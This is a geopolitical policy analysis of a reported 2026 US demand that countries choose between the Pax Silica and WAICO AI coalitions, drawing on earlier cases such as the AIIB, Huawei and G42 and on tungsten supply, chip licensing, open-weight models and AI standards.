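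The sample is too small to rule out that Chinese or Russian outlets used "AI cold war" elsewhere, but it is evidence against the idea that they introduced the phrase. The phrase also describes the two coalitions' memberships poorly. Even if the European Union's signature counts for all 27 member states, more than a hundred countries belong to neither coalition, and Kazakhstan belongs to both.

### Which claims the documents support

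The Chinese newspapers' main claim, that American officials wanted countries to take sides, is well supported. The draft ruled out holding both memberships, and the official said that was the purpose. But Qi and Yin used the present tense, writing that the United States "is reportedly pressuring" dozens of countries, when Reuters had reported only a draft.

China Daily also accused Washington of drawing red lines "through exclusionary clauses". The description fits one sentence in the draft letter, which no government had signed, but neither the *Pax Silica Declaration* nor the AI Opportunity Statement contains such a clause. The Global Times used the phrase "Western dominance", but the Declaration sets no such goal, and its signatories include Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

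Zhou Mi's reading is better. The AI Opportunity Statement is softer than the Declaration, relies on the same idea of "trusted" partners, and came out of a Pax Silica summit. But calling it an upgrade is an overstatement, because it omits the Declaration's language on dumping and overcapacity.

China's own record is at odds with some of these arguments. "Committed to openness" overstates China's position, given its mineral curbs of 2025 and the report that it might limit foreign access to its best models. Lin's principle that countries may choose their own partners also conflicts with China's treatment of Lithuania, whose trade it blocked over the Taiwanese office in Vilnius. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is a question of sovereignty, not partnership.

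The Russian items contain fewer claims to check, and their errors are mostly careless. "Demands" and "ultimatum" are too strong for an unsent draft. Darth Sahara said the letter was addressed to Pax Silica members, although several of the 35 governments had never joined. Argumenty Nedeli presented the choice between memberships as one between AI "platforms", but the quoted passages don't mention whose systems a country uses. It was more cautious than Reuters about the penalty, writing that countries "may" be excluded. Antipov called Pax Silica a "closed club", but it had admitted ten new members in June and Washington had just invited Bangladesh.

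### What the articles cannot show about readers

The coverage shows what editors chose to publish, but it isn't evidence of what people believed, because we can't tell from it how many people read the stories, whether they trusted the outlets, or whether they already held the same views. The English editions of Global Times and China Daily are written mainly for foreigners, so they are a poor guide even to what most Chinese readers saw.

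This matters most in Kazakhstan, where many people read Russian and could have seen RIA's dry summary, Xinhua's Russian version of Lin's answer or Darth Sahara's headline about their own country. These would leave quite different impressions, and the sample doesn't show which of them reached Kazakh readers. To measure an effect, researchers would need to ask similar people the same questions before and after the story broke, and find out which reports they had seen.

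Even politicians' reactions are hard to trace to a particular article. Two members of Singapore's parliament filed questions about the coalitions in September, but they could have learned about the issue from Reuters, a Chinese newspaper, The Next Web's article with "cold war" in the headline, or a colleague.

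## What earlier US demands to stay out of Chinese projects achieved

Earlier US demands to stay out of Chinese projects had very different results. In 2015 the United States urged allies not to join a new Chinese-led development bank, and 57 governments founded the bank anyway. From 2018 it pressed allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their new mobile networks, and some did. In 2023 it got most of what it wanted from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that needed American chips. The demands worked best when the United States controlled something the other side needed and could not get from China.

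### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013 to lend for roads, power plants and similar projects. Twenty-one Asian governments signed a first memorandum a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, a 2017 briefing for US lawmakers, says Washington reportedly urged its allies not to join, ostensibly because the bank might undercut the standards of existing lenders such as the World Bank. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) says Treasury officials privately told South Korea and Australia that the bank would challenge American dominance in development finance. Washington is not known to have named a penalty for joining.

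Britain applied to join the AIIB on 12 March 2015, the first G7 country to do so. The White House accused it of "constant accommodation" of China, according to a Financial Times story carried by Dawn as *US attacks UK over China stance*. Countries kept joining despite the rebuke. Saudi Arabia joined two days after Britain's announcement, bringing the total to 26, according to Brookings' *Joining the club*, and France, Germany and Italy soon agreed to join. By mid-April there were 57 prospective founders, after China approved a last group that included Sweden, Israel and Poland, according to Dai's *AIIB founding members rise to 57* (2015). Wang studied the timing of the applications and found that countries were more likely to join if their neighbors already had.

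China had also given governments a reason to join the bank early. It set a deadline of 31 March for becoming a founder, and founders would get extra votes and a part in choosing the bank's managers. WAICO kept accepting founders after its ceremony, so it put much less pressure on hesitant governments.

Only three G7 members, the United States, Japan and Canada, stayed out at the start. Qian and colleagues attribute Japan's decision to its relationship with Washington. Japan itself said the bank first had to prove its standards, and it also had a leading position in the older Asian Development Bank to protect, so it is hard to say how much the American request mattered. Canada applied in August 2016, and AIIB (2017) announced its approval the following March. Canada missed out on the founders' privileges by waiting, but there is no sign of greater harm.

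Countries that ignored Washington also faced only minor consequences. Qian and colleagues examined how the United States voted on 3,633 World Bank projects in 73 countries between 2004 and 2019. After the AIIB opened, American representatives became less likely to support projects in founding countries that usually sided with Washington at the United Nations. They did not change how they treated founders less aligned with Washington, or countries that joined after the United States dropped its opposition. This suggests that Washington directs its displeasure at friendly countries. But the penalty had little practical effect, because about 99 percent of the projects that the United States declined to support went ahead anyway. The study includes only 19 founders, all of them World Bank borrowers, so it can't show whether Britain or Germany faced consequences.

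The Obama administration gave up quickly. On 31 March, the deadline, the Treasury secretary said the United States was ready to welcome the bank. Four weeks later, according to The Washington Times (2015), President Obama denied that his government had pressed allies to stay away, though the Financial Times had described the lobbying while it was happening.

By September 2026 the AIIB had 111 approved members and had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). Qatar, a Pax Silica member, hosted that year's annual meeting six weeks after the draft letter leaked. Five of the seven founders of Pax Silica (Britain, Australia, Israel, Singapore and South Korea) had also helped found the AIIB. Joining the Chinese-led bank against American advice had not kept them out of a US-led coalition ten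 years later.

Joining the bank may have served American aims better than a boycott would have. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese officials distanced the bank from the Belt and Road after European governments applied to join, and that the bank co-financed most of its first projects with established lenders. Jacob Lew, Obama's Treasury secretary, credited American pressure for improving the bank's rules. The allies that joined deserve at least as much credit, since they could vote on those rules.

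### Huawei and fifth-generation networks

Huawei was a leading maker of equipment for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. American officials argued that the company answered to the Chinese Communist Party and could spy on its customers' traffic. They used threats and offers to try to get other governments to ban it. In March 2019 the US ambassador in Berlin warned that Washington might share less intelligence with Germany if it let Huawei help build its network. In Brazil, American officials offered financing to operators that bought from Huawei's competitors.

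Australia had banned Huawei in August 2018, largely because of its own security assessment. In Britain, American sanctions on Huawei achieved more than American lobbying. Despite months of that lobbying, Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G network. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology by any manufacturer, including Taiwan's TSMC. Britain reversed its decision in July, barring operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and telling them to remove what they had by 2027. Ministers said they did so because the new sanctions had made Huawei's supplies less reliable.

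The State Department's version of this campaign was the Clean Network, a list of countries and companies that promised to avoid Chinese suppliers the department considered untrustworthy. Keith Krach ran it as the department's top economic official, the role Helberg had in 2026. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo counted 40 countries on the list on 14 October 2020, in the U.S. Department of State's *The Transatlantic Alliance Goes Clean* (2020). Krach soon claimed 49 in an interview for Bloomberg's *U.S. Sees More Support for ‘Clean Network’ Plan to Counter China*, and 60 by January 2021, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *State Department Optimistic That Biden Will Build On Trump Administration’s Fight*.

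These totals greatly overstate the number of bans. Pompeo said a country met the criteria if it had adopted the EU's 5G "toolbox", a set of recommended security measures that left each government to decide what to do about Huawei. In June 2023 the European Commission found that only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its operators on removing Chinese components from the core of their networks, and gave them until the end of 2026.

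Other governments refused. Hungary welcomed Huawei months after Pompeo warned in Budapest that using Huawei equipment would make cooperation with the United States harder. Brazil let Huawei supply its commercial 5G networks, though it set stricter rules for a separate government network.

Companies sometimes moved before their governments did. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, which has an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, lists the Canadian operators Bell and Telus as having chosen Nokia and Ericsson over Huawei. Canada's government did not announce a ban until 2022. The two European manufacturers made it much easier to comply, because a country could give up Huawei and still have a 5G network.

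### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 runs data centers and develops AI, and its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on its ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies. Weeks later, according to Fortune (2024), G42 announced that it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

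G42 agreed to withdraw from China after talks with the US government, which assured it of continued access to American technology such as Nvidia's chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Decoder's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*. Microsoft invested the $1.5 billion in April 2024. Fortune reported that Microsoft's president joined G42's board and that Microsoft said it had developed the deal in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments. A White House official later welcomed the deal because it had forced G42 to cut its ties with Huawei, according to Fast Company Middle East's *White House praises $1.5 billion Microsoft-G42 deal for cutting Huawei ties*.

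The most detailed account is *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, who visited the country in late 2024. G42 told them it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, although a representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. G42 also said it had sold its stakes in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and two other Chinese companies. The UAE's embassy helped arrange the visit, so the researchers were given the account that Abu Dhabi wanted to present to Washington.

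In return, G42 got a large part in the American AI build-out. It and a partner company were building three data centers for Microsoft, with room for 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The US government reportedly approved the first export licenses in late 2024, for a site that Microsoft operated. In November 2025, two years after the break with China, the Commerce Department authorized G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

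The break with China was only partial. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that the same national security adviser oversees. The state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, two months after Xiao said nobody could work with both sides. One senior strategist told the CSIS researchers that Emirati policymakers regarded a complete break with China as "anathema".

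Despite US pressure, the Emirati government kept Huawei in its mobile networks, where Chinese equipment was good and plentiful, but it gave up Chinese suppliers at its leading AI company. Officials repeatedly told the researchers that they gave up those suppliers because they believed the United States was ahead in AI. China could not make enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's. The researchers warned that the UAE might turn back to Chinese companies if that changed.

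Emirati officials also complained that American rules kept changing and that nobody would tell them how to earn better treatment. Huawei cited the licensing delays in its sales pitches. In January 2025, more than a year after G42's break, the outgoing Biden administration still put the UAE in its second tier for chip exports. The UAE joined Pax Silica a year later but has continued to balance its ties with the US and China. Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister, told Axios in June 2026 that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through cooperation with trusted partners.

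### How the 2026 draft compares

| Case | What Washington could withhold | Whether China offered a substitute | Whether the commitment to Washington was binding | Whether allies acted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB, 2015 | Goodwill and symbolic World Bank votes | Yes, a new source of loans | No commitment existed | No |
| Huawei, 2018–2020 | Intelligence from allies, chips from Huawei | Yes, until sanctions made Huawei's supplies doubtful | The Clean Network was political, national bans were binding | Partly |
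| G42, 2023–2024 | Advanced chips and American investment | Not in the quantity G42 needed | Yes, through contracts and export licenses | Hardly relevant |
| Draft letter, 2026 | Pax Silica's benefits, most of them still to come | Yes for models and training, much less for advanced chips | No | Unclear |

The draft letter is weak on the first of these points, because no quoted passage mentions withholding American chips. Losing those chips would hurt Kazakhstan or Singapore far more than exclusion from Pax Silica.

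China's substitutes for American technology have improved since G42 made its choice. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a Chinese industrial policy that promotes two of them, cheaper chips and strong open-weight models. The models are the stronger substitute, because the largest data centers still need American chips.

The lack of a legal commitment affects what each side can rely on. G42 had to meet license conditions, and the Microsoft deal reportedly barred it from using the chips for surveillance, but in exchange it could expect specific shipments. A signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration has no comparable assurance. Caixin Global's commentary *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) says the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that joining would not oblige it to choose between China and the United States. If so, the State Department was drafting the opposite rule within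 three months. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer doubted that governments should bet on Trump's policies lasting.

Washington's position is better than in 2015 in one respect. JNS's *Does China’s world AI coalition change the global order?* points out that the AIIB attracted G7 members and WAICO has not. Without a G7 member such as Britain to follow, a hesitant government would find it harder to sign. But a government can stay out of WAICO without punishing those who join, and no other Pax Silica member is known to have endorsed the exclusivity demand.

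The AIIB case is the closest match to the draft as Reuters quoted it. In both cases Washington objected to membership in an intergovernmental organization that China had designed, said it overlapped with American-backed work, and had no strong penalty ready. But the AIIB had $100 billion in capital, while WAICO mostly offers training and cooperation, so a government would give up less by staying out of WAICO. If American officials made chip licenses depend on leaving WAICO, G42 would become the better comparison.

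The three cases fit the idea that exclusivity demands succeed when Washington can withhold something essential, China cannot replace it, and the other side gets a specific reward for complying. They can't establish how much each condition matters, because the G42 case met all three and the AIIB case met none. Huawei falls in between, and how far the demands succeeded there depends on whether one counts promises or bans. G42 was also a single company with a powerful chairman, who could order a change that a cabinet might have debated for years.

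These famous cases are also a poor sample because they leave out governments that quietly obeyed or ignored an American demand. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many such demands the US made.

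## What exclusion would change in supply chains and technical standards

Pax Silica owns no mines, issues no chip licenses and writes no technical standards, so excluding a country from it would have interrupted very little trade in late 2026. Analysts expect bigger effects later, but those depend on mines and rules that do not yet exist. Kazakhstan had the most reason to worry about exclusion, but its current trade in tungsten, for example, is far from the forecasts.

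### From the mine to the chip

Tungsten is a very hard metal that withstands great heat. Its ore usually contains less than one percent tungsten, so miners crush and sort the rock on site to make a concentrate worth shipping. A refinery turns the concentrate into ammonium paratungstate (APT), a white salt that other plants convert into metal powder. *Value-Chain Series: Tungsten* (2026), by the Shanghai metals-data company SMM, reports that China mines about 80 percent of the ore and that most of the refined material passes through the APT stage before going into drill bits, special steels and chemicals. SMM estimates that scrap supplies about a third of the market.

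A small part of the tungsten supply ends up in chips. Chemical companies combine very pure tungsten with fluorine to make a gas, which chip factories use to fill the microscopic holes that connect transistors to the wiring above them. Each chip needs very little, but a factory can't switch to another metal without changing its manufacturing process. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, the US government's annual summary for the metal, estimates that 60 percent of American consumption goes into cemented carbide, mainly for cutting tools and parts that resist wear. A shortage would probably hurt metalworking and drilling companies long before it stopped a chip factory, which could outbid them for the small amounts it needs.

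The United States depends on China for many other minerals too. China is a leading supplier of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States relies most on imports, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). The agency also counts 14 minerals, including antimony and tungsten, that China restricts from export to the United States. For many of them, China's share is largest at the refining stage. China produces almost all of the world's raw refined gallium, a metal used in some high-speed chips.

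### Kazakhstan's tungsten in numbers

Kazakhstan mined no tungsten in 2024, but its Boguty mine opened in April 2025 and accounted for most of that year's increase in world output. The table gives Saloum's 2025 estimates in metric tons of contained tungsten. The percentages and the last row are calculated from those estimates.

| Tungsten in 2025 | Metric tons | Share of world mine output |
|---|---|---|
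| World mine output | 85,000 | 100% |
| China's mine output | 67,000 | 79% |
| Kazakhstan's mine output | 2,400 | 3% |
| US mine output | 0 | 0% |
| US imports of ore and concentrate | 1,700 | |
| US imports in other forms, including scrap | 10,000 | |
| US exports in all forms | 4,700 | |
| US imports minus exports | 7,000 | |

Kazakhstan mined 3 percent of world output, but 13 percent of the 18,000 tons available to buyers who want to avoid China. Its output was equal to about a third of American net imports. On these figures, Washington had good reason to want Kazakhstan as a supplier.

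However, the tungsten was going to China. *Will developments in China drive tungsten prices to new highs in 2026?*, by the minerals consultancy Project Blue, reports that China has imported 6,900 tons of concentrate (gross weight) from Kazakhstan since the mine opened. Concentrate is typically 65 percent tungsten trioxide, which is 79.3 percent tungsten by weight. At that grade, the shipments would contain about 3,600 tons of tungsten, well above Saloum's estimate for the mine's first year. The concentrate may have been poorer, or the official estimate may be too low, but the shipments were large enough to account for everything the mine produced. China is an unsurprising destination, because the Chinese company Jiangxi Copper is one of the main shareholders in the Hong Kong-listed company that operates Boguty.

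This trade would have continued unchanged if Washington had excluded Kazakhstan in the fall of 2026. It would also have continued if Kazakhstan had left WAICO and stayed in Pax Silica, because neither membership requires a mine to change its customers.

Even if Boguty's owners wanted American buyers, the ore would first need refining. About 85 percent of US tungsten imports in 2025 were processed material or scrap. The country exported almost as much ore and concentrate as it imported, which suggests that American plants had little use for more. Saloum counts seven American companies that can convert concentrate, APT, oxide or scrap into powders and chemicals, but does not say how much more they could handle. Byrappa and colleagues' "refinery bottleneck" applies here, because more Kazakh concentrate would not help American manufacturers much unless someone outside China refined it.

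### The American-backed mine

The US is counting on a different deposit, Northern Katpar. Its American developer, Cove Kaz Capital Group, was still at an early stage there in August 2026, when it appointed engineering firms to carry out a definitive feasibility study (Mishra, 2026, *Cove Kaz Capital Group engages operators for Kazakhstan tungsten DFS*). Such a study estimates a mine's construction cost and whether it can make money, and lenders normally want to see one before they commit.

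In November, The Northern Miner's *US lenders said to cool on Trump-linked tungsten plan* (2026) reported that US government lenders were not planning to approve $1.6 billion for the venture, which has links to President Trump's sons. The proposed financing was up to $900 million from the Export-Import Bank and $700 million from the International Development Finance Corporation, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Cove Kaz*. Both agencies had issued preliminary letters. The developer responded that work was on schedule and that it had not yet formally applied for construction financing. The lenders could still approve the financing once the study is finished.

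This episode is better evidence of the value of Pax Silica membership than the speeches at the June summit. Kazakhstan had been a member for more than four months, and the coalition's leading government still had no plans to finance the Kazakh mine most useful to it. The project is also older than the coalition, so exclusion wouldn't automatically end it. Saloum dates the announcement of a joint venture between Kazakhstan and the United States to October 2025, two months before the first governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

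Kazakhstan has other tungsten projects. The Kazakh company Esil-Mining wants to start commercial production at Aksoran in 2028, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Tungsten*. The mine is designed to process up to a million tons of ore a year. Both figures are company targets, and the project was first launched more than a decade ago, so 2028 may well be optimistic.

### Who would lose more if Kazakhstan left

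On minerals alone, the United States would probably lose more, although the loss would mostly be of possible future supply. It has not mined tungsten commercially since 2015, and prices show how little spare supply there is. During 2025, after new American tariffs and Chinese export controls, the price of concentrate in Rotterdam rose from $266 to $551 per unit (7.93 kilograms of contained tungsten). A large mine in a friendly country would be very valuable to American manufacturers, even if it took years to build.

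Kazakhstan would have no trouble selling its tungsten ore. Project Blue forecasts that Chinese mines will keep struggling through 2026 and that little new supply will reach the market, so Chinese refineries will want all the concentrate they can get. China is already buying increasing amounts from Myanmar. Tungsten is also a small business for Kazakhstan, whose 2025 output was worth about $115 million at that year's average price of $380 per unit.

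Kazakhstan would lose a second bidder for its tungsten. Its government wants to refine metal at home, and *Two Giant Tungsten Deposits Could Test Kazakhstan’s Push Beyond Raw-Material Exports* (Kemelova, 2026) presents two large undeveloped deposits as a test of that ambition. A Chinese refinery has little reason to help build a competitor next to the mine. Kazakh officials can bargain for a local plant much more easily if an American company also wants the ore.

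Both governments had this sort of exchange in mind when Kazakhstan joined. Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev expected investment, technology transfer and new industries, including mineral processing and battery production (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*). Helberg mentioned Kazakhstan's mineral reserves and its position on the Middle Corridor, a trade route across the Caspian Sea that avoids Russia. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so without this route any metal bound for the West would have to cross Russia or China.

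Alimzhanov makes the most optimistic forecast, that joining Pax Silica will attract foreign investment in Kazakhstan's minerals, energy and data centers, and he supports it with the country's record as a supplier. Kazakhstan produced about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, and officials say it supplies roughly a fifth of the titanium used in aerospace, with Boeing and Airbus among the customers. But Kazakhstan built this trade without Pax Silica, which suggests that Western companies would keep buying if the country were excluded.

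The United States also has alternatives, which limit its loss. It has given awards under the Defense Production Act to tungsten projects in Nevada, New Brunswick and Yukon. Saloum reports large reserves in Australia, a founder of Pax Silica. Manufacturers can recycle more scrap or replace some tungsten carbide with other materials, though Saloum warns that most substitutes reduce the need for tungsten without eliminating it.

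### Access to American chips and models

Kazakhstan has the stronger position on minerals but not on chips, which the data center at Ekibastuz needs and the United States controls. Leaving Pax Silica would not by itself cut off the supply, because the Commerce Department licenses advanced chips under separate rules that do not depend on membership.

The department's conditions for other sales show that it usually looks at supply. In January 2026 it began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Applicants must certify that the exports won't materially delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A government's memberships could affect how an official judges the risk of chips reaching the wrong user, but the effect would be informal and hard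 to prove.

An excluded country would also keep whatever access it had to American models through companies' websites and apps, because Pax Silica membership does not guarantee access. In June, Washington cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models, whether or not their governments had joined. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Mythos, the version for cybersecurity work, was still available only to some "trusted" American organizations.

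In practice, exclusion would therefore mean slower or stricter treatment of license applications, the same risk Singapore would run by joining WAICO. Nobody has measured such an effect, and it would be hard to separate from ordinary delay. Kazakhstan, for example, waited for a license for its first supercomputer before Pax Silica existed.

### How good the alternatives are

A country that lost access to the best American models could switch to open-weight ones. The best open-weight models come from China, and by late 2026 they were only a few months behind the best American models.

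The most recent measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a benchmark score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. An excluded government that distrusted Chinese models could use an American one instead, but it would be a further 84 days behind. RUSI reported that Kazakhstan already uses American weights in its two main Kazakh-language models.

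Other estimates from 2026 are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. For the best proprietary models, the length they can handle has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If a leading proprietary model manages 12 hours, the open model released at the same time manages about seven. Mozilla concludes that users can choose either for jobs under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but the research group Epoch AI, which does not, also found an average gap of about four months.

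Benchmarks can exaggerate how useful a model is at work, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They say almost nobody used DeepSeek's 2025 model, R1, for economically valuable work. These are the judgments of industry analysts, not the results of a controlled comparison.

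Getting new models three or four months late hardly matters for most public services. A tax office that wants a chatbot in Kazakh needs good Kazakh data far more than the best current model. The delay matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model.

An open-weight model also needs chips to run on. A government can run a small model on a few servers, but the strongest ones need expensive data center hardware, and serving a whole country takes a lot of it. So open weights would help an excluded country keep access to models, but they wouldn't replace a license to buy American chips.

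### What Beijing would allow

A country relying on Chinese models would also depend on Chinese export policy, which was changing at the time. In July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The limits could cover both closed and open models, though perhaps only future ones. OODA Loop, summarizing a Financial Times report, wrote that Beijing might stop foreigners from downloading some model weights but would still let them use the services.

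Security was one motive. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) wrote that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could worry about such a model for the same reason American officials worried about Mythos.

The official plan followed on 16 October. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026 of the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology") proposes to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Companies must already register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad, naming the buyer, destination and intended use.

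The plan is milder than the July reports suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Xinhua quotes a ministry spokesperson on how the rules would apply to models that contain restricted technology:

| How a foreign customer uses the model | Treatment under the October proposal |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a link from the customer's own software | No export control |
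| As a light version on the customer's own device | No export control |
| From weights that the developer has already made public | No export control |
| From a new open-source release | Automatic license |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license |
| In a data center the customer controls | Export license |

A government that wants to keep its data away from the Chinese company would prefer the last arrangement, which is also the one Beijing wants to control most closely. Access through a Chinese service is the easiest option for Beijing to approve, but also the easiest to switch off later. Open releases are the exception if licenses for them really are automatic, because an excluded country can then download a new model and keep running it without further approval.

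On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said that AI companies could carry on with business as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Two approvals within a week are encouraging for foreign users, but this lenient start doesn't guarantee that Beijing will approve a much stronger model in 2027.

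The spokesperson also promised that China would give "more convenience and support" to technology exports that WAICO members need for training, technology sharing and building rules together. This is the most specific advantage of WAICO membership that Beijing has offered. The spokesperson didn't say which licenses would become easier to get, or whether a country that had signed but not ratified would qualify.

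If the promise is real, a government that left WAICO to please Washington might find it harder to get restricted Chinese technology. American officials could also cite the promise of better terms on technology for members as evidence that WAICO does more than hold seminars. The United States and China would then both be rewarding governments for joining their side, though neither had published detailed terms.

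### How countries agree on AI standards

Technical standards are agreed descriptions of how to do something, such as test an AI system or manage its risks. The main international standards for AI come from a joint committee of two Geneva-based bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country takes part through one national standards body. Experts propose a subject, write a draft and revise it after comments, which often takes about three years. The national bodies then vote on it.

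A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 national bodies vote, all of them participating members, the draft needs 27 votes in favor and fails if 11 vote against. Countries have a strong reason to compromise because a fairly small minority can block a text.

Standards like these are voluntary. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organization should assign responsibility for its AI systems and manage their risks. A company can ignore it until a law refers to it or a customer demands a certificate. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base their technical regulations on suitable international standards.

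Exclusion from Pax Silica would change none of this. The Kazakh and Chinese standards bodies would both remain in ISO. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no technical standards that a departing member would have to replace.

### What WAICO could add

WAICO could influence standards without writing any if its members agreed on a position before an ISO vote. In the example above, 11 of them would be enough to block a draft, but they couldn't pass one on their own, and many WAICO signatories may not vote in the AI committee. Governments also don't always vote the way their diplomatic partners do, since the experts who advise them often work for companies with their own interests.

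Training is a more likely route. China is writing many AI standards for its own market. In July 2026 its cybersecurity standards committee published a draft on grading the security of AI applications, with comments open until September 2027, according to China Briefing. A developing country with no rules of its own could adopt such a text almost unchanged, especially if its officials had studied it in Shanghai. This would be the informal influence Milev expects. There is no evidence yet that any country has adopted a Chinese AI standard because of WAICO, which has probably not begun work.

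The effect could also be good for business. Hao (2026), in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, predicts that WAICO could lower some of the costs of adopting AI if it supports compatible standards, stronger institutions and wider access to technology. A company that sells in Laos, Cambodia and Indonesia would prefer one set of requirements to three. But the forecast depends on whose standards are compatible. If WAICO members agreed on rules that matched one another's but differed from everyone else's, trade within the group would become cheaper and trade with outsiders more expensive.

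### What two sets of rules would cost

A company that faces two sets of rules has to test and document its product twice, and repeat some of that work whenever it updates the model. The extra cost depends mainly on how much of the work it can reuse. In a hypothetical case where meeting one set of rules costs $200,000, meeting the second would cost $40,000 if 80 percent of the tests and documents satisfied both, and another $200,000 if none did.

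The second approval would hurt small companies most because its cost does not shrink with sales. A firm that sells $2 million a year would spend 2 percent of its sales on it in the good case and 10 percent in the bad one. A firm that sells $2 billion would spend only 0.01 percent even in the bad case. Two sets of rules would therefore favor large American and Chinese companies over the small developers that Kazakhstan and Singapore hope to encourage.

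Contradictory rules are worse for companies than different ones because more testing cannot resolve the conflict. If one government requires a company to store its records locally and another requires it to hand the same records to a foreign inspector, the company has to build two products or give up a market. Singapore's reported worry about incompatible standards makes sense because its companies sell to both sides.

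China has tried to impose a separate technical standard before. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in China would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI, which was incompatible with the one used in ordinary Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a few Chinese companies to get access to the standard. Beijing suspended the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and ISO members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. The episode shows that a split is possible, but that a large exporter has strong reasons to avoid one.

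### Why standards may stay shared

The opposing view is that a dispute over membership need not affect technical standards, because Pax Silica concentrates on supply chains and WAICO on training and cooperation. Josephine Teo's answer to Singapore's parliament implied something similar. Hao reads the different choices of Southeast Asian governments as reflecting their needs and existing partnerships rather than a clear regional split.

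China's export proposal is decent evidence for this view. Companies would automatically get licenses to export restricted AI technology if they needed to do so to help write international standards. Beijing would be unlikely to make this exception if it planned to abandon ISO and build a rival system. Washington and Beijing also announced an AI dialogue on 26 September, according to Milev, and AsiaOne reports that it includes a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments will need at least some common definitions to warn each other about dangerous AI.

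AI rules already differ within a single coalition. The European Union and the United States both belong to Pax Silica, but the EU has a detailed AI law while the Trump administration wants light regulation. A company that sells in Berlin and Boston already has to deal with both sets of rules. Excluding Kazakhstan would not make those rules more alike or add a new set.

Shared technical standards are therefore the more likely outcome, at least for subjects such as testing methods and definitions. A split is easier to imagine in laws and government purchasing. For example, a ministry could require suppliers to hold a certificate from a trusted country, even if both sides used the same ISO test. WAICO's future decisions on "building rules together" will be better evidence of a split than either coalition's membership list.

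### The predicted effects, ranked by evidence

The ranking is based on the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Official data and existing rules come first, then promises, then forecasts.

| Rank | Predicted effect | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluding Kazakhstan would not redirect its present tungsten exports | Saloum's output figures and Project Blue's trade figures | Strong |
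| 2 | An excluded country would still need American export licenses for advanced chips, as members do | Existing US rules | Strong on the law, weak on how officials would treat it |
| 3 | It could use open-weight models about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones | Raschka's measurements, with similar results from Mozilla | Fairly strong for now, less so for future releases |
| 4 | WAICO members would get some Chinese technology more easily | A Chinese ministry's promise, reported by Xinhua | Moderate |
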